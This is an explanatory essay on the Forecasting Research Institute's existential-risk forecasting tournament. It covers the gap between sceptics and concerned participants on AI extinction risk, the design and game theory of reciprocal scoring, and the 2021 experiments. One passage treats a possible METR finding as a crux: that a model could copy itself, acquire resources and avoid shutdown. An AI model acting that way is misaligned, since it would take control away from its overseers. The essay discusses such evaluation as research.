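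Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which Rosenberg and colleagues count as moderate evidence that poor engagement did not cause the disagreement. The evidence is only moderate because FRI had picked people who disagreed by a factor of 250, who are probably harder to persuade than most, and because the concerned participants put in far less time than the sceptics. Still, the gap remained very large even though the collaboration removed several features that XPT participants had complained about.

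This project had no control group either, so a researcher who saw only the forecasts might have credited the sceptics' arguments with changes that had other causes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a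 finding, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so on average they expected the answer to change their estimate very little.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including mass death and great misery. Both thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to general views about the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others.

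These answers are some evidence against the idea that people disagree more when they have to wait longer to find out who was right. The two groups came closest on the next thousand years, where the wait is longest. The questions covered different outcomes, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it suggests that many of the participants really disagreed about timing.

FRI's later designs separated collecting forecasts from trying to change them. The survey of nuclear experts only collected forecasts. Karger reasoned that because XPT participants had hardly changed their views, a survey would capture most of what a long tournament could, and FRI could survey the same experts again later. Morris describes plans for a panel of forecasters and question writers who would work together over several years, mainly to find better early-warning questions.

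FRI planned tighter rules for debates. Each side would have to restate an argument to its opponents' satisfaction before rebutting it, and the opponents would have to do the same with the rebuttal before replying. Both sides would also agree in advance on which short-run results would change their estimates of the long-run risk.

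## Reciprocal scoring and forecasts of other people's forecasts

The organisers could use votes to reward good arguments about 2100, but they also wanted to reward good forecasts. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Hadshar reports that those who predicted the others' answers most closely earned a higher reciprocal score.

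Suppose the AI expert from the earlier example forecasts a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. She predicts that the experts will say 4% and the superforecasters 0.5%. If the targets are the final medians of 3% and 0.38%, her predictions are off by 1 and 0.12 percentage points. Her own 3% forecast does not affect her reciprocal score. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement mentions bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted others' forecasts, but it gives no formula.

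In their planning report, Karger and colleagues call this pairing of questions "shadowing". They thought people forecasting distant events would be more careful if they knew someone would check part of their work within days. They therefore expected accuracy to decline more slowly as the events get further away than it does when forecasters wait decades for feedback.

### Why predicting others might lead to the truth

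In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest, rather than their own favourites. Reciprocal scoring similarly rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, so it needs to give them some reason to look for the truth.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed choosing forecasters with strong records, dividing them into independent groups and paying each person for predicting the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to find the best available answer should try to find it too. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

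The planning report shows how this can fail. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy answer is 0, a quick web search suggests 100 million and careful modelling suggests 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all choose the same one of these answers, nobody can gain by switching alone, so each answer is an equilibrium, including the lazy one.

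Now suppose Anna always works carefully, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does. Suppose also that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number, an assumption Karger and colleagues call a common prior. The three can then win only if they all say 500 million. Karger and colleagues conclude that only the careful equilibrium remains, even among ten million forecasters.

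That conclusion also assumes that Bob and Charlie trust each other to try for the prize. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, Bob wins nothing whatever he does, so he may as well say 0 and save himself the work. In practice, the researchers pay people for being close to a median, so most of the team has to be careful, because one careful person can't move the median. If eleven members of a team say 0 and the twelfth says 500 million, the median is 0.

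### Four safeguards

Karger and colleagues propose safeguards against four ways forecasters could win without seeking the truth. One is stereotyping, where a forecaster who thinks the other team is alarmist predicts that it will give high risk estimates, regardless of the evidence. They suggest using superforecasters, whose track records give the other team little reason to expect bias.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language might ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Large teams that share information reduce this temptation. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 28% for a team of 12. Whoever finds the article must still convince enough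 teammates to move the median.

The planning report recommends discouraging laziness by recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to discussions and holding contests for the best rationale. It recommends anonymity, monitoring and more than two teams to guard against collusion between friends on different teams. The organisers could also compare each forecast with that of a randomly chosen member of another team.

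The XPT followed some of this advice. Participants mostly used anonymous usernames, and they competed to write useful rationales. But about half the people whose forecasts they had to predict were experts, who had not been selected for their performance in earlier tournaments. The groups also did not stay independent. By the fourth stage, participants could see other teams' forecasts, so anyone revising a prediction then could look up some of the forecasts they were trying to predict.

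### A model of honesty and effort

The 2021 paper and the planning report give a formal model, which adapts work by the economists Myatt and Wallace. Each forecaster tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

*U* = −*a*(*f* − *t*)² − *b*(*f* − *m*)² − *C*(*e*)

Here *f* is her forecast, *t* is the true answer and *m* is the average of the others' forecasts. The parameter *a* is the value she places on the truth for its own sake, *b* is the prize for matching others, and *C*(*e*) is how much her effort *e* reduces her payoff. Her effort gives her a private signal *s*, an estimate that is right on average and has a variance of 1/*e*, so quadrupling her effort halves its typical error.

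Once she has her signal, her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects the truth to be and what she expects others to say:

*f* = [*a* × E(*t*) + *b* × E(*m*)] ÷ (*a* + *b*)

In the model, she has a flat prior, which means she considers every possible answer equally likely before doing any work. Her best estimate of the truth is then *s*. If the others report their signals, their errors cancel out and their average equals the truth, so *s* is also her best estimate of *m*. She therefore reports *s*, which is what she believes.

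Forecasters report honestly only if *a* is greater than zero. If *a* were zero, they would care only about the prize, and they could all add two percentage points to their signals without anyone gaining by stopping. If they also care about the truth, each person's best response to others adding two points is to add 2*b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) points, which is less than two. As everyone repeats this reasoning, the addition shrinks to zero.

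Karger and colleagues leave the cost of effort general. If each unit of effort costs *c*, an honest forecaster expects to lose *a*/*e* from missing the truth, *b*/*e* from missing the others' average and *ce* from the work itself. The total is lowest when

*e* = √[(*a* + *b*) ÷ *c*]

With *a* = 1, raising the prize from 0 to 3 doubles her effort and halves the variance of her signal. Doubling her effort again would take a prize of 15. The organisers can use the prize for matching others' forecasts to pay for research now, since they can't yet pay for accuracy about 2100.

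### When everyone starts from the same estimate

The flat prior is unrealistic for extinction because participants had all read some of the same earlier estimates. The worked example below replaces that prior with a shared starting estimate of 1%. This extension is not part of Karger and colleagues' model.

Each forecaster forms a belief by giving a weight of *h* to her own signal and 1 − *h* to the shared estimate. If *h* = 0.5 and the shared estimate is 1%, a forecaster whose signal is 5% believes 3%. She expects other people's signals to average 3% too, but because they also give half the weight to the shared estimate, she expects their beliefs to average only 2%. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, her best forecast is (3% + 3 × 2%) ÷ 4, or 2.25%.

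The others can make the same calculation and lower their own forecasts, which gives her a reason to go lower still. To find where this ends, let *w* be the weight that everyone's report gives to their own signal. Since she expects the others' signals to average what she believes, her own signal has a weight of *wh* in her prediction of their average. Her best response therefore has to satisfy *w* = (*ah* + *bwh*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), which gives

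*w* = *ah* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *bh*)

In the example, *w* is 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2. She reports 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%, although she believes the figure is 3%.

Adding forecasters does not fix this. If the true probability is 5%, the average belief is 3% but the average report is 1.8%, however large the group. A larger prize makes the problem worse if *h* stays the same. With a prize of 15 instead of 3, she reports about 1.2%. In practice, the larger prize would lead her to do more research, which would increase *h* and offset part of the effect.

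Research on beauty-contest games supports the general concern. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen, who showed in 2014 that when two people earn more the closer their answers are, their answers in equilibrium reveal common knowledge. Information that only one of them has does little to help that person match the other.

The XPT reduced this problem by asking forecasters for both their own forecast and a prediction of other people's forecasts. The forecaster in the example could enter 3% as her own view and predict 2% for the others. The prize then rewards only the 2% prediction. It may encourage research that also improves her own forecast, but it does not directly reward her for reporting that forecast honestly.

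### The 2021 experiments

Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, 1,479 people recruited through Prolific answered ten questions about 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They had up to five minutes for each question. They answered each with five values, ranging from one they thought had a 5% chance of exceeding the true answer to one they thought had a 95% chance.

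The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for accuracy, which the researchers called Brier scoring. Another competed for the same prizes by matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for the prizes, so accuracy didn't affect their chances of winning. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave inconsistent answers, 1,284 participants remained, not counting the superforecasters.

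The errors in this table are medians, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better:

| Group | People | Error of middle forecast | Error of all five forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

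Reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring on the middle forecast, the main measure (*p* = 0.40), and clearly better than no reward for accuracy (*p* = 0.001). It did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring on all five forecasts together (*p* = 0.03). The result is encouraging but does not prove that the two methods are equally good. The standard errors are about 0.05, so a difference of 0.1, roughly half the benefit of rewarding accuracy at all, could easily go undetected in the main comparison.

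The experiment was also an easy test of honesty, because the instructions told the reciprocal group that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win, and participants had little idea what the superforecasters would say about the weather or earthquakes. For New York's highest temperature that day, the panel's median was 82°F, the reciprocal group's was 76°F and the Brier group's was 77°F. Participants had no stereotype to copy, so they could do little except try to forecast the temperature. They could copy one when forecasting AI risk, because people know a lot about who tends to be worried about it.

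The second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody can ever resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately introduced various policies. They considered 11 single policies and two packages. During the two-week tournament, the forecasters worked alone for four days and then discussed the questions within their teams. Their bonuses depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

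The teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for deaths in 2021, although the 2021 comparison covered only five policies. For both years, the teams favoured a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Some of their rankings, such as the low one for banning gatherings of more than 50 people, fit later research. But they thought a stay-at-home order was the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

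The teams agreed but still made large errors. Their combined median forecast was about 110,000 deaths in 2021 without new policies, and the median of their 95th-percentile forecasts was 300,000. By late September 2021, the United States had reported almost 317,000 deaths that year. The study had no group working under another scoring rule, so it can't show whether reciprocal scoring contributed to the error.

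In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and put the average difference at 15%. Asked why, forecasters could give several reasons:

| Reason for reporting something else | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| Their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if inaccurate | 7 |
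| They thought they could see patterns in how forecasters would respond | 5 |
| The other team might be biased | 4 |
| The other team might lack some information | 3 |

The most common reason is similar to the worked extension, in which people move away from their own beliefs and towards those they think everyone shares. The planning report relies on forecasters like these to prevent stereotyping, but four of them had allowed for bias in the other team.

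### Did better predictors know more?

In the XPT, participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The pattern appeared among both experts and superforecasters. Hadshar compares the AI forecasts of each whole group with those of its members who were in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring:

| Outcome | All superforecasters | Top-scoring superforecasters | All AI experts | Top-scoring AI experts |
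|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.46% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 0.002% | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The difference is especially large among the experts, but only five of them were in the top fifth, so their median is the middle one of five forecasts. There were 16 top-scoring superforecasters.

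These figures are a reason to give the lower estimates more weight if predicting others well is a sign of good judgement, but a person can also score well by having typical opinions. Suppose two participants use no skill in predicting other people and just assume that everyone shares their own forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. One forecasts 0.4% and the other 20%. The medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, so the first participant misses by 0.02 and 2.6 percentage points, and the second by about 20 and 17.

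This favours low estimates because the medians are close to zero. A forecast can be at most 3 points below a median of 3%, but up to 97 points above it. If the organisers measured errors in percentage points, the largest errors would come almost entirely from worried participants. Measuring errors as ratios would reduce this imbalance, since forecasts of 0.3% and 30% would then be equally far from 3%.

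Assuming that others agree would also explain Karger and colleagues' finding that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. But ordinary opinions don't fully explain the top scores. On extinction by 2100, the top scorers' medians were below the medians of both groups. Someone who assumed that everyone else put the risk at 0.088% would have done worse on that question than someone who assumed 1.5%, which lies between the groups. Unless the top scorers did well mainly on other questions, many of them must have recognised that others were more worried than they were.

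Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Experts had no similar advantage in predicting other experts, perhaps because they came from several fields and knew less about one another's views.

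Hadshar also notes some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring forecast the near future more accurately, though nobody knows whether this extends to distant dates. If the low estimates came from general forecasting skill, the most accurate short-run forecasters should have tended to give low estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such tendency when it measured accuracy on the first 38 resolved questions. Short-run accuracy may be too noisy to reveal a weak relationship, but the result makes a high reciprocal score a weaker reason to believe the lower estimates.

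More statistical detail would help. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) about the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) working paper. It later asked an AI model, Claude, to compare the working paper with the journal article. Claude judged that the authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including one for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that this judgement might be mistaken and invited the authors to respond under FRI's announcement, but no reply appears there.

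### Two groups with different starting points

The three-person example works only if careful people expect to reach the same answer. In the XPT they often didn't, and the two groups still disagreed widely about AI after months of discussion.

The original version of reciprocal scoring would distort people's reports when their own beliefs differ from the forecasts they expect from others. Suppose an expert believes 3%, expects a superforecaster panel to say 0.4% and can enter only one number. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, her best answer is (3% + 3 × 0.4%) ÷ 4 = 1.05%, which is neither what she believes nor what she expects the panel to say. The XPT let her report both separately, but her prediction of 0.4% shows only what she thinks superforecasters believe. She may not consider their view good evidence about extinction.

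The planning report warns that "the unknowability of priors is critical". Forecasters who already know where the other team stands can predict its answer without studying the question. This was hard to avoid in a persuasion tournament, because the months of debate that FRI hoped would improve people's forecasts also taught them what the other side believed and why.

The XPT's version is closer to an approach that Karger and colleagues attribute to Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. This assumes that every school has part of the truth and that someone who understands them all can better combine their views. FRI could test that idea more directly by scoring participants only on how well they predict the group they disagree with. Neither worried experts nor sceptical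 superforecasters could then do well by assuming that everyone shared their views.
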